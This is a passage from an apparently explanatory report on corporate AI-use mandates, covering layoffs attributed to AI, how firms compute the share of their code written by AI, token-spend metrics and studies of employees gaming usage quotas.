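Amazon's reply to Paoli was mostly about the climate. A spokesman called the claim that the company had abandoned its climate goals "categorically false". On job cuts, he pointed to a memo in which the head of human resources, Beth Galetti, said AI lets companies innovate much faster than before. Paoli reports no answer to the complaint about forced use. Amazon came closer to answering it in October 2026, when Terkowitz (2026) said in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the result matters more than which tools an engineer uses.

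Some of the discontent at Amazon is about the tools themselves. *Sloppenheimer* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that employees use a Slack channel to share memes mocking the company's faulty AI coding product. A better product would resolve that complaint but worsen the fear of being discarded.

One recent cause of that fear was Amazon's announcement, the month before the letter, that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, or 4% of its office workforce. Jassy had already told staff in June that AI would mean fewer people in some existing jobs and more in others, according to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Fortune (2025) said at the time that AI replacing workers probably didn't explain most of the cuts, and that Amazon was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other infrastructure.

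### The layoffs at Coinbase

Coinbase's chief executive, Armstrong, who had ordered engineers to set up AI tools, later cut jobs and gave AI as one of his reasons. On 5 May 2026 he announced that the company would lay off 14% of its staff, just under 700 people. *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Armstrong blamed a downturn in the cryptocurrency business for part of the cuts, but that his main aim was a flatter company that moves faster. It would have no more than five layers of management below him, and "player-coaches", who do their own work while each overseeing 15 or more people, would replace managers who only manage.

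Armstrong said AI had influenced the decision because engineers were working much faster, nontechnical staff were now writing code, and the company was automating many routine processes. He also planned "AI-native pods", some with just one person directing agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers. He described the company he wanted as an intelligence with "humans around the edge aligning it".

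Armstrong didn't say how many of the jobs he would have cut without AI, or without the downturn, and he may not know. He also had a reason to emphasise AI. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that investors dislike hearing about business problems but reward a company that says it is laying people off to become more efficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called blaming unrelated layoffs on AI "AI washing".

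An engineer who set up Cursor because Armstrong told her to could reasonably see the order as a step toward the layoffs. She and her colleagues learned to work faster, and a year later he gave that speed as a reason for needing fewer people. He may not have planned this when he gave the order, but once the company knows that three people can do the work of four, it can cut jobs whenever business turns bad.

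A mandate can make an engineer who fears for her job open an AI tool, but it can't easily make her show her manager a shortcut that halves her workload. Each layoff that an executive attributes to AI gives her another reason to hide it. This weakens the case for mandates as a remedy for slow adoption, which assumes that an order can overcome the fear of job loss. A credible promise not to cut jobs because of time saved with AI would address that fear more directly, though a company in a downturn might not be able to keep it.

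Armstrong's reorganisation could also affect code review, although he gave no order about it. A one-person pod has no teammate to review its pull requests, so someone from another team or an AI program would have to do it. A player-coach who oversees 15 people and has their own work would have little time to help.

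## How companies calculate the share of code written by AI

Armstrong's goal of having AI write half of Coinbase's code was a target for the company's AI code share, the percentage of its code that it attributes to AI. This is different from the share of engineers who use AI. *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Armstrong's staff had expected to need up to six months to get 50% of engineers using the tools. Larridin, a company that sells AI measurement software, gives the example of a team where 70% of people use AI each week but AI produces only 10% of the code.

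To calculate the share, a company has to decide which code counts as AI's work and what total to divide it by. Companies make these choices differently, and many don't say what they chose.

### Counting the same work in different ways

Suppose the engineer from the invoicing example spends a week on new features. A coding agent drafts 900 lines. She deletes 400 of them and types 300 of her own. The resulting 800 lines merge in eight pull requests, seven of which contain some of the agent's code.

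| What the company counts | AI's part | Total | AI code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines produced | 900 | 1,200 | 75% |
| Lines merged | 500 | 800 | 62.5% |
| Pull requests containing AI code | 7 | 8 | 87.5% |

All three percentages are correct. The first counts text when it is first written, so it includes the 400 lines that the engineer threw away. Google has used a measure of this kind. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) divide the number of characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers type. The formula excludes pasted text and doesn't subtract suggestions that an engineer accepts and later deletes.

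The same post gives an acceptance rate, which is easy to confuse with the AI code share. Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three-quarters of a second, and the accepted suggestions made up 50% of the characters.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, counts later in the process. Its "AI contribution rate" is the share of committed lines that AI generated. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request usually contains one or more. If the engineer deletes the agent's 400 unwanted lines before committing, this method gives 62.5%. If she commits the full draft first and deletes those lines afterwards, the result may be higher, depending on how the software treats deleted lines.

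The share also depends on how edited lines are counted. If the engineer changes a word or two in 200 of the agent's 500 surviving lines, those 200 are still AI code under Larridin's definition because an AI tool produced the first version, so the share stays at 62.5%. A tracker that credits each line to whoever last changed it would count those 200 lines as hers, along with the 300 she typed, and the AI share would drop to 37.5%.

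The pull request count is the loosest of the three measures, since a pull request counts as AI work even if an agent wrote only one line of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI work rose to about 90%, but AI may have written much less than 90% of the code in them.

The share also depends on whether the total includes old code. If the invoicing service already had 99,200 lines, all written by people, then after this week AI has written 500 of its 100,000 lines, or 0.5%. Headlines often omit the word "new" from "new code", although including old code can change the share more than any other choice.

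### Google and Microsoft

Google has published the share of its code written by AI for longer than most companies have. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) reported that 3% of new code, measured in characters, came from accepted AI suggestions. By June 2024, the share measured by Chandra and Tabachnyk had reached 50%. Yet that October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company, according to McKenna (2024).

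The two 2024 figures probably measure different things, since otherwise AI's share at Google would have roughly halved in four months. Pichai likely divided by a larger total, perhaps one that included pasted code, but Google hasn't published the definition behind his figure.

Pichai's later figures rose quickly. Shibu reports that he put the share at "well over 30%" in April 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives 50% for fall 2025 and 75% for April 2026. The real increase was probably large, but Google may also have changed how it counts. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Pichai now calls the company's workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. A formula based on accepted suggestions doesn't fit this work well, because an agent can edit a file without an engineer accepting each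 suggestion.

In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described a Chrome browser team that was on track to finish a two-year job in three months, but he didn't update the 75% figure. The example is more informative about what AI achieved than that figure, though it is a projection for one team that Google chose to mention.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI generated 20% to 30% of the company's new code, according to Shibu, but he gave no formula. *What percentage of your code should be AI-generated?* (Bansal, 2025), a blog post for the code-review company CodeRabbit, describes the Google and Microsoft figures as covering "new or existing code". Microsoft has decades of old code, so AI would have had to write an enormous amount to account for 30% of the total. Microsoft's internal dashboards track the percentage, so the company evidently has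 some way of counting it. Nadella's estimate is 20 months old and is a poor guide to the current share.

### Coinbase's goal of 50%

In August 2025 Armstrong said that AI wrote 33% of Coinbase's code and that he wanted 50% by the end of September. The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase's daily code is AI-generated* (2025) reports that two weeks later he put the share at about 40% of daily code and his target at more than 50% by October.

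Armstrong's 33% and 40% figures may not be comparable. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that AI had written about a third of "the company's code", while Shibu calls the same figure both a share of new code and a share of Coinbase's code. The 40% was a share of the code written each day. Armstrong probably meant new code both times, since Coinbase could hardly have replaced a third of its existing code in a few months. He didn't say how the company decided which code was AI-generated, or how it counted code that an engineer had edited.

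It is unclear whether Coinbase met the goal. On 4 September, The Block described the company as on course, but the share was still about ten percentage points below it.

Armstrong reported the rising share soon after his order to set up the tools. Without a figure from before the order, nobody can tell how fast the share was already rising, so the increase can't be credited to the order. Google's share also rose that year, from "well over 30%" in April to 50% in the fall. Google's increase doesn't show what would have happened at Coinbase without an order either, because Quiroz-Gutierrez lists Google's chief executive among those who had mandated or strongly encouraged AI use.

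### Anthropic's several numbers

Anthropic has published a more precise definition than the other three companies, but its leaders have also given looser figures. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

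*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across the company, but thought the share would be closer to 90% if the count included all code that was of any use, such as a script that an engineer runs once and never merges. The estimate rested partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it fully.

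In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, according to Fortune (2026). He said he no longer made even small edits by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure for May, when Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

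Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production code that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code, which explains much of the difference, according to a footnote. The company calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work. The remaining 20% also includes code that ordinary software generated automatically, so people typed less than 20% of the total.

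The most recent figure comes from an amended document for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The article doesn't say what Anthropic counts as a contribution. The share has risen since May if Anthropic still counts only merged lines, but some of the difference may come from the definition if it includes scripts again.

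According to the same document, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all by hand, would contribute 4,500 at 45 times that rate. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of those lines, 450 would remain. Engineers are unlikely to type more than four times as much as they did before they had agents, so Claude's share may be well above 90%, or many of the other lines may also come from software.

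A company's AI code share can rise without its engineers writing less. An engineer who types 100 lines a day and starts merging another 900 from an agent goes from 0% to 90% while typing as much as before, but her output hasn't become ten times as valuable. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Agents have improved a lot since then, but Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own figures for the second quarter of 2026, when its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. It said the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain.

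The table separates the results that these companies have reported from the targets they have set.

| Company | Date | AI code share | What it counts | Result or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2024 | 50% | Accepted characters, out of those accepted and typed | Result |
| Google | October 2024 | More than 25% | New code, with no published formula | Result |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, with no published formula | Result |
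| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | New code, with no published formula | Result, given as a range |
| Coinbase | August 2025 | 33% | Probably new code | Result |
| Coinbase | September 2025 | About 40% | Code written each day | Result |
| Coinbase | By October 2025 | More than 50% | Code written each day | Target; unclear whether met |
| Meta | By mid-2026 | Similar to Google's 75% | No definition reported | Target |
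| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged production lines traced to Claude | Result |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 90% | "Code contributions" | Result |

### What a target on this number rewards

The definition matters most to an engineer when her rating depends on it. One Shenzhen department requires AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code. The engineer in the worked example would miss that target if the company counted merged lines, because AI generated 62.5% of hers.

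The developer's simplest way to raise the AI share of her code would be to keep everything the agent writes, but even with the 400 lines she had deleted, AI would have written only 900 of 1,200 merged lines, or 75%. If she kept her own 300 lines, she would need more than 1,200 from the agent to pass 80%. She could also stop making fixes by hand. In a week when she merges 800 lines, fewer than 160 could be her own, so the agent would have to write about half of what she now types. Describing a wrong word to the agent takes longer than correcting it herself and uses tokens, but the corrected line would count as AI's.

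Deleting those 400 lines may have been her most useful work that week, because nobody will have to review or maintain them. A target for the share of code written by AI gives her a reason to keep them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a number becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up.

A developer who learned to give her coding agent clearer instructions might have to correct less of its first draft, which would help the company and raise her share of AI-written code. But her manager would see the same percentage for a colleague who had stopped correcting the agent's mistakes.

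Programmers at the Shenzhen company have also found that the tracker doesn't always recognise AI code. It can tell AI code from handwritten code only if programmers follow a set procedure when they generate code, and some don't want to change how they work. The tracker, which was about three months old, also had bugs. A recent graduate there, whom Huxiu calls Liu Ming, builds AI applications and has a share that stays around 92%. He spent half a day installing the tracker.

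Liu told Huxiu that programmers post screenshots in the tracker's group chat every day, demanding to know why it has classed their AI code as handwritten and asking its developers to change the record. Huxiu does not mention anyone complaining that handwritten code was classed as AI code, and a programmer would have little reason to report that error, since it raises the score. If the developers correct only the errors that programmers report, the department's official share of AI code will gradually rise even if AI use does not increase.

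This account comes from one employee of a company that Huxiu doesn't name, so it can't show how often the tracker is wrong. But any company that judges employees by their share of AI-written code can expect similar disputes, because someone has to decide whether a line counts as AI-written when an agent drafted it and a person changed it.

### Who checked the code

The three percentages in the worked example describe where the code came from. They would be the same whether a colleague read all 800 lines, approved them after a glance or never opened them, so a company would need separate records to know who reviewed the code.

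*Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pichai described Google's AI-generated code as approved by engineers. The Decoder writes that human developers review it. Approval and review may differ, because an engineer can approve code without reading it closely. Pichai's description also doesn't specify whether the engineer who approves a change is the same one who instructed the agent.

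A company has to measure code review separately from the share of its code written by AI. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests used to receive substantive review comments, and that 54% did after it introduced a team of AI agents to review nearly every pull request. The share of code written by AI would not have shown the low starting point or the improvement. The 54% also doesn't measure how much code people read, because the AI reviewers write comments too.

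Armstrong has warned against careless use of AI in systems that move money. A single percentage for all of Coinbase can't show whether its engineers follow that advice. The company could reach 50% by having AI write all of its internal tools and none of the code that transfers customers' funds, or by having it write half of each. Customers would have more reason to worry about the second case, especially if no person had read the transfer code.

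## What token counts reveal about an engineer's work

Token spend is the easiest usage metric to collect because AI providers count tokens for billing. A company can know how many tokens each engineer used even if it doesn't know how much of its code AI wrote.

### How companies meter tokens

Each time a coding agent calls a model, the provider records the number of tokens sent and returned. At JetBrains these calls pass through an internal gateway, which logs the time, agent, model, number of tokens and cost. An engineer's token spend for a week is the total for her calls. The log doesn't show what any call was for. According to Agarwal and colleagues, providers don't share the content of sessions by default, and few companies record it themselves. A manager may see that an engineer used eight million tokens on Tuesday without knowing whether she was building an invoice button or asking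 the agent to explain someone else's code.

Most of those tokens are old text. The agent resends the whole conversation with every request, including the files and error messages it has read. Suppose each exchange adds 5,000 tokens of new text. The first request sends 5,000 tokens and the twentieth sends 100,000. The twenty requests send 1.05 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. If the engineer had started a new conversation after the tenth exchange, and hadn't needed to repeat anything, the total would have been 550,000.

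Providers cache the earlier text in a session and charge less for re-reading it, but they still count its tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which used nearly a billion tokens. Re-read text made up 94.8% of them, and text that the models wrote made up 0.4%. Between the first and last tenths of a session, the average amount of re-read text rose from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens per response, while the models wrote about as much as before. When the engineer asked for help understanding something, the median request used 182,000 tokens, even though the agent usually opened no files and ran no commands.

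The same pattern appears beyond this one engineer, whose habits may be unusual. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 480,000 tokens sent per request in Claude Code, 99.3% of them from the cache. At JetBrains, the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

### Why the same task can cost ten times as much

Two engineers can give agents the same task, get equally good results and use very different numbers of tokens. Part of the difference comes from the model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software, with tests that check whether the agent fixed each one. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Most of these models are from 2025, so the ranking is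 out of date, but the choice of model still matters. At JetBrains, engineers used 45% more tokens in weeks when they used only a newly released model than in weeks when they didn't use it, for the same number of commits.

Token counts also depend partly on luck. Bai and colleagues had each model try each problem four times. The attempt with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one with the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Accuracy rose modestly from the lowest-token attempt to the next one up and then levelled off. In the high-token attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

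Cost also depends on the tool, the program that decides what to send the model and when to stop. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison in which the cost of one merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between tools running the same model.

An engineer's habits also affect how much an agent costs to run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five SWE-bench problems. Cutting a full description of the problem down to a short user story raised spending by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one problem. But at the lowest effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, pasting in the raw output of the failing tests cost less than any other realistic description on four of the five problems. The effort setting made a much bigger difference than the description. An average run cost $0.12 at the low setting and $0.56 at the maximum. The agents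 solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time, so the more expensive runs had little room to do better.

If the effects of tool and effort setting were independent, an engineer using the costlier tool at the maximum setting would spend about 12 times as much on a task as a colleague using the cheaper tool at the low setting. She might not know it, because the maximum setting may be her tool's default.

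### The JetBrains study

Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks, from 29 June to 2 August 2026, and compared each engineer's weekly token use with her commits that week. JetBrains had set no target and AI use was voluntary, so the engineers had little reason to inflate their counts. Even so, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens.

Differences in output explain little of this. The researchers sorted the weeks into five groups by output, measured in commits, and within each group compared a week at the 90th percentile of spend with one at the 10th. The high-spending week used 39 times as many tokens in the group with the smallest gap and 240 times as many in the group with the largest.

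Those comparisons mix people with different jobs and habits, so the researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In a week when an engineer used twice her usual number of tokens, she made about 10% more commits. That is roughly one extra commit, since the median active week had eight. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. The link between engineers was about as weak: those who used twice as many tokens as others made about 8% more commits.

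The researchers then tried to predict token spend from four work metrics: commits, lines changed, commits linked to bugs, and days with a commit. These explained 38% of the variation between engineers when tested on engineers whose data the researchers had held back. They explained only 13% of the week-to-week variation in an individual engineer's spend. A manager who knew all four numbers still couldn't explain most of the differences on a token dashboard. Totaling the figures by team didn't strengthen the link between token spend and output.

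Knowing an engineer's role and team helped even less, and gave worse predictions than guessing that week's average. At Microsoft, engineers were much more likely to try an agent if their colleagues had used it, but at JetBrains an engineer's spending was only weakly related to her teammates'. Colleagues may have more influence on whether someone starts using agents than on how much she uses them.

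Token counts show who works heavily through agents. The engineers who spent the most were largely the same throughout the five weeks, so past spend is useful for budgeting. That matters at companies such as Uber, which used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

Token counts are a less reliable measure of adoption because the result depends on the threshold a company chooses. When the programmer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its people used agents every week. Yegge proposed counting only those who used at least four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both sides could be right, since a few heavy users account for most of the tokens. The share of engineers above a fixed threshold would also probably rise whenever a new model used more tokens for the same work.

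Some analytics vendors divide token cost by merged pull requests and call the result a return on investment. In the JetBrains data, an engineer used only about 20% more tokens in a week with twice her usual commits, so her tokens per commit fell by 40%. A ratio like this would make her look far more efficient than usual, even if she had worked with the agent in the same way and just had more small changes to make.

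### What commits miss

Commits are a rough measure of work. An engineer can save the same change as one commit or as six, and fixing a typo counts as much as fixing a bug that took a week to find. Commit counts also leave out code quality, design and code review. An engineer who spends a day using an agent to understand a colleague's pull request uses more tokens without adding any commits.

Agarwal and colleagues could correct for some of this. When they used lines changed to adjust for how engineers split their commits, weeks with twice the commits had about 40% more tokens instead of 20%, still far from double. They also checked whether commits came later than the tokens used to produce them. The link between the two was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days, so weekly totals should capture most of it.

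Only about 4% of tokens were used in weeks with no commits. But up to an estimated two fifths of all tokens didn't vary with the week's commits. That share could include both wasted effort and useful work that never becomes a commit.

A JetBrains survey suggests that engineers' token counts include tokens used on tasks other than coding and on output that turned out to be wrong or poor. The company collected anonymous answers from 412 employees, about 16% of its staff, which the researchers couldn't link to anyone's token records. Technical staff had used coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often to analyse data, brainstorm or research a topic, and for coding in only 63%. One respondent had fixed a bug in a system they knew nothing about. Of the 67 useful answers about what had wasted respondents' time, about half described wrong or poor output.

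The respondents reported a median saving of ten hours a week, which is hard to reconcile with the small differences in commits. They may have spent some of the saved time on work that doesn't produce commits. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a trial of early 2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster.

An engineer's use of AI can take up her colleagues' time. Of the 299 employees who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Team leads handled it more often than others. An engineer who generates a long design document adds to her own token count, but that count doesn't include the hours her colleagues spend reading the document.

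These results don't show what a token target would do. If the link between each engineer's own token spend and her commits were causal, a target that doubled her spend would raise her commits by about 10%. But JetBrains engineers chose when to use agents, presumably when they had suitable work. An engineer told to double her token use may not have twice as much suitable work, so the gain could well be smaller. JetBrains also builds AI tools, so some of its token use may have come from engineers testing its products.

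### Huang's rule

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees low token spend as a sign that something is wrong. On a podcast in March 2026, he described what he called a "thought experiment" in which an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* reports that he compared an engineer who used only $5,000 worth to a chip designer who insisted on paper and pencil instead of design software. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he could imagine giving every Nvidia engineer a token budget of about half their base pay so that they could be "amplified 10 times".

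Huang has a point about the engineer who uses $5,000 worth of tokens. If agents make most engineers much more productive, someone who barely uses them may be missing out, and her manager should probably ask why. But this doesn't justify a $250,000 minimum. A company judges a chip designer by her chips and has no reason to care if she used the design software for fewer hours than her colleagues.

The minimum is also very high. At the earlier price of $5 per million tokens, $250,000 buys 50 billion tokens a year. The engineer whom Vartziotis and colleagues followed used about a billion in ten weeks, or roughly five billion a year, and with the discount on re-read text, Huang's budget would buy even more. Nvidia may not be spending that much yet. When someone asked Huang whether the company was spending around $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, he answered, "We're trying to," according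 to *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least $250K* (Buntz, 2026).

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) tested the rule in October with a simulation of two years' work by teams of developers and AI agents. Each week new features arrive and the team builds them, introducing some bugs. Tests and AI reviewers catch some of the bugs, and the rest reach customers and cost money. For each of 432 sets of assumptions, a program searched for the team with the lowest total cost per feature, counting salaries, tokens and the damage from bugs.

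In the cheapest teams, the median ratio of agent costs to developer costs was 0.32, which would mean $160,000 worth of tokens for an engineer on $500,000. Herbold concludes that Huang's rule is "not far off" but depends strongly on the project. The best teams often spent less than half as much on tokens as on developers if work arrived slowly, the agents were weak or bugs were expensive, and more than half when all three conditions were reversed.

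The median depends on which cases Herbold included, so it doesn't describe a typical company. In a quarter of the cases, a single team receives 1,000 pieces of work a week, a load Herbold calls unrealistically high. The simulated developers earn between $100,000 and $250,000, but the price of having an agent build a feature doesn't depend on their pay. If a company doubled everyone's salary, Huang's rule would require twice as many tokens for the same work.

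The simulation gives little support to the idea that high token spend signals efficiency. Spend was highest relative to salaries in scenarios where the agents were as weak as the cheapest ones but cost ten times as much as the best. Teams with these agents beat teams without any in only 44% of comparisons, compared with 99% for teams with the best agents. Herbold recommends measuring the total cost of each delivered feature, including the cost of bugs that reach customers, rather than token spend.

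On average, the cheapest simulated teams used 61% of their agent budget to look for bugs and 28% to build features. If real teams did the same, much of their token spend would go to checking code and produce few commits of its own. But Herbold had to assume most of the inputs. For example, the simulation treats the share of benchmark problems an agent fails as the rate at which it creates bugs. In the mixed teams, people supervise most of the agents, but only tests and AI reviewers find bugs, so the results can't show what human reviewers would add.

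### Simulated employees who try to use more tokens

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when people try to use tokens just for the sake of using them, which Herbold's simulation doesn't cover. One AI model plays an employee who supervises another model, the agent that does the work. Some of the simulated employees had instructions to maximise interaction and be hard to satisfy ("token-max"), while the others had instructions to get a correct result at the lowest cost and then stop ("outcome-max").

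The main experiment used 15 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Bai and colleagues also used. Neither model had access to the tests used to check whether its fix worked. The token counts in the table are low because they exclude text re-read from the cache.

| Problems, by estimated human repair time | Token-max: solved | Outcome-max: solved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62.2% | 66.7% |
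| 15 minutes to an hour | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| An hour or more | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| All problems | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Average tokens per attempt | 21,100 | 9,400 |

Overall, the economical employees solved almost the same share of problems with less than half the tokens. But they did much worse on the hard ones, where they sometimes accepted a fix that didn't work.

Two pairs of attempts show that extra checking can be wasteful or useful. In one pair, the agent's first fix was correct both times. The outcome-max employee accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the token-max employee asked for more tests, edge cases and documentation, and used 33,602 tokens without making the fix any more correct. In the other pair, both first fixes were wrong. The outcome-max employee said the fix looked good and stopped at 4,456 tokens. The token-max employee asked whether existing code would still work, which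 led the agent to repair the fault, and used 30,901 tokens in total. A manager who saw only the token counts could not tell these two cases apart.

Xu and colleagues also simulated two firms that replaced their three lowest-ranked employees after each of five periods. The first ranked employees by token use, and the second mainly by correct solutions per dollar of computing cost. The firms produced work of similar value, about $7,800 at the first and $8,200 at the second, but the first had costs of about $21,000, compared with $5,600 at the second. The ranking alone can't explain the difference in costs, because employees at each firm were also instructed to behave in line with its ranking.

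The same problem limits what the simulation can show about real employees. Because the researchers told the models how to behave, the results show what happens if employees drag out their work with an agent, but not whether a token target would make them do it. In a separate test, the researchers told the simulated employees the goal but not how to pursue it. Both groups solved 37.5% of the problems and used similar numbers of tokens, about 183,000 and 175,000 per attempt. This test was too small to rule out a real difference.

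A simulated employee also has no job to lose, no bonus and no colleagues watching a leaderboard. It can't get tired of reading an agent's output or feel embarrassed about approving a bad fix. Real engineers differ in how much they care about these things, and a simulation can't measure how many would waste tokens to meet a target or how many would ignore it. A real engineer with a quota could also fix the fault with few tokens and then leave an agent running on something pointless, whereas the simulated employees could use tokens only on the problem they had been given.

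## How workers meet a usage target without doing useful work

A worker whose employer wants her to use AI more can look for work it would help with, or she can work as before and add AI use that helps nobody. The second option is usually easier and counts the same under most usage metrics.

Goodhart's law applies to usage targets as well as to targets for AI code share, and Roytburg cites it in connection with Amazon's token counts. A person who sends an AI assistant 200 queries a month when nobody has set a target has probably found many uses for it. Once the company requires 200, she may be sending them only to meet the requirement.

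### Rewarding one task out of several

In a 1991 paper that Gong and colleagues cite, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer pays for a measurable task, the worker does more of it, partly by taking time and attention from the others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity.

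An engineer who finds all her tasks equally tiring, and earns no bonus for any of them, has no financial reason to prefer one and may well divide her week the way the job requires. If her employer starts paying a bonus for each hour on one measured task, even a small bonus will lead her to keep moving hours to that task. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer that also needs the unmeasured tasks may therefore do best to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure one task perfectly.

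A company that counts AI queries is in a worse position than the school judged by test scores, because it isn't measuring any of the tasks it wants done. Test scores reflect some learning, but a query is only a step toward a sales pitch or a bug fix and has no value if nothing comes of it.

### A simple model of a quota

Suppose a worker would send *u* useful queries a month if nobody counted them, and her employer requires *Q*. If she wants to comply with as little effort as possible, she sends her useful queries plus however many empty ones she needs to reach *Q*, which is max(0, *Q* − *u*).

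A worker who makes 90 useful queries adds 110 empty ones to reach a target of 200. If the employer cuts the target to 100, she adds only 10, so her measured use falls by half while her useful work stays the same.

| Useful queries a month | Empty queries at a target of 200 | Empty queries at a target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 170 | 70 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 |
| 150 | 50 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

If the model is right, many workers should finish the month exactly on the target, and lowering it should remove mostly empty queries.

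The model assumes that everyone complies and that padding takes no time away from useful work, although that lost time was Holmström and Milgrom's main concern. It also assumes that a mandate can't increase the number of useful queries. Defenders of mandates would disagree, since they expect people to discover uses for AI once they have to try it.

### What happened at the medical-device company

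Gong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong had the text and time of every query that staff at the medical-device company sent to its AI assistant from March to December 2025. It is not a software company, and the roughly 5,000 employees under the quota work in sales, research, technical support and administration. They use the assistant mainly to look things up in the company's documents and customer records.

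Employees who sent fewer than the required 200 queries in a month got a formal warning the first time. Those who repeatedly missed the target were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had ever sent a query rose from 14.8% before the order to 46% by the end of April, the first full month under the quota, and to 59.1% by the end of June. The order applied to every branch at once, so there is no unaffected branch for comparison, but another cause for such a large rise in one month seems unlikely.

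Even so, about four in ten employees had never used the assistant after three months of warnings and possible fines. Over the whole ten months, employees sent no queries in nearly half of the monthly records. The model's assumption that everyone complies was therefore wrong for much of the staff. Gong and colleagues don't report how many fines the company imposed, and employees may have learned that fines were rare.

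Employees who did use the assistant behaved much more like the worker in the model. In months when an employee used it, they sent exactly 200 queries 12% of the time and more than 220 only 5% of the time. Early in the month, each workday accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7 to 8%. People who turn to a tool only when it helps would finish the month with a wide range of totals and wouldn't wait for the deadline.

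The researchers counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent earlier that month, or was personal or off-task. An AI model sorted the queries by topic, using the employee's job and department as context. Its answers agreed well with those of three people who sorted a random sample of 1,000 queries.

By this definition, 31% of queries under the 200 target were low quality. One employee asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer would destroy its omega-3, another asked for a groom's speech, and a third told the assistant about lost friendships and regrets.

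### What disappeared when the company halved the target

In July 2025, headquarters cut the quota from 200 to 100 without having looked at what employees were asking. It did so because branches had reported that employees found 200 time-consuming and difficult.

The chief executive's office announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took it as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 still enforced 200 queries at the end of the year.

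This confusion let the researchers compare employees who had different targets in the same month. Suppose average use falls from 100 queries to 65 in a branch that switches to the lower target, and from 100 to 94 in a branch that doesn't. Something other than the target probably explains a fall of six, so the researchers would attribute the remaining 29 to the lower target. The study makes this comparison across all 42 branches and adjusts for lasting differences between individual employees.

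| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
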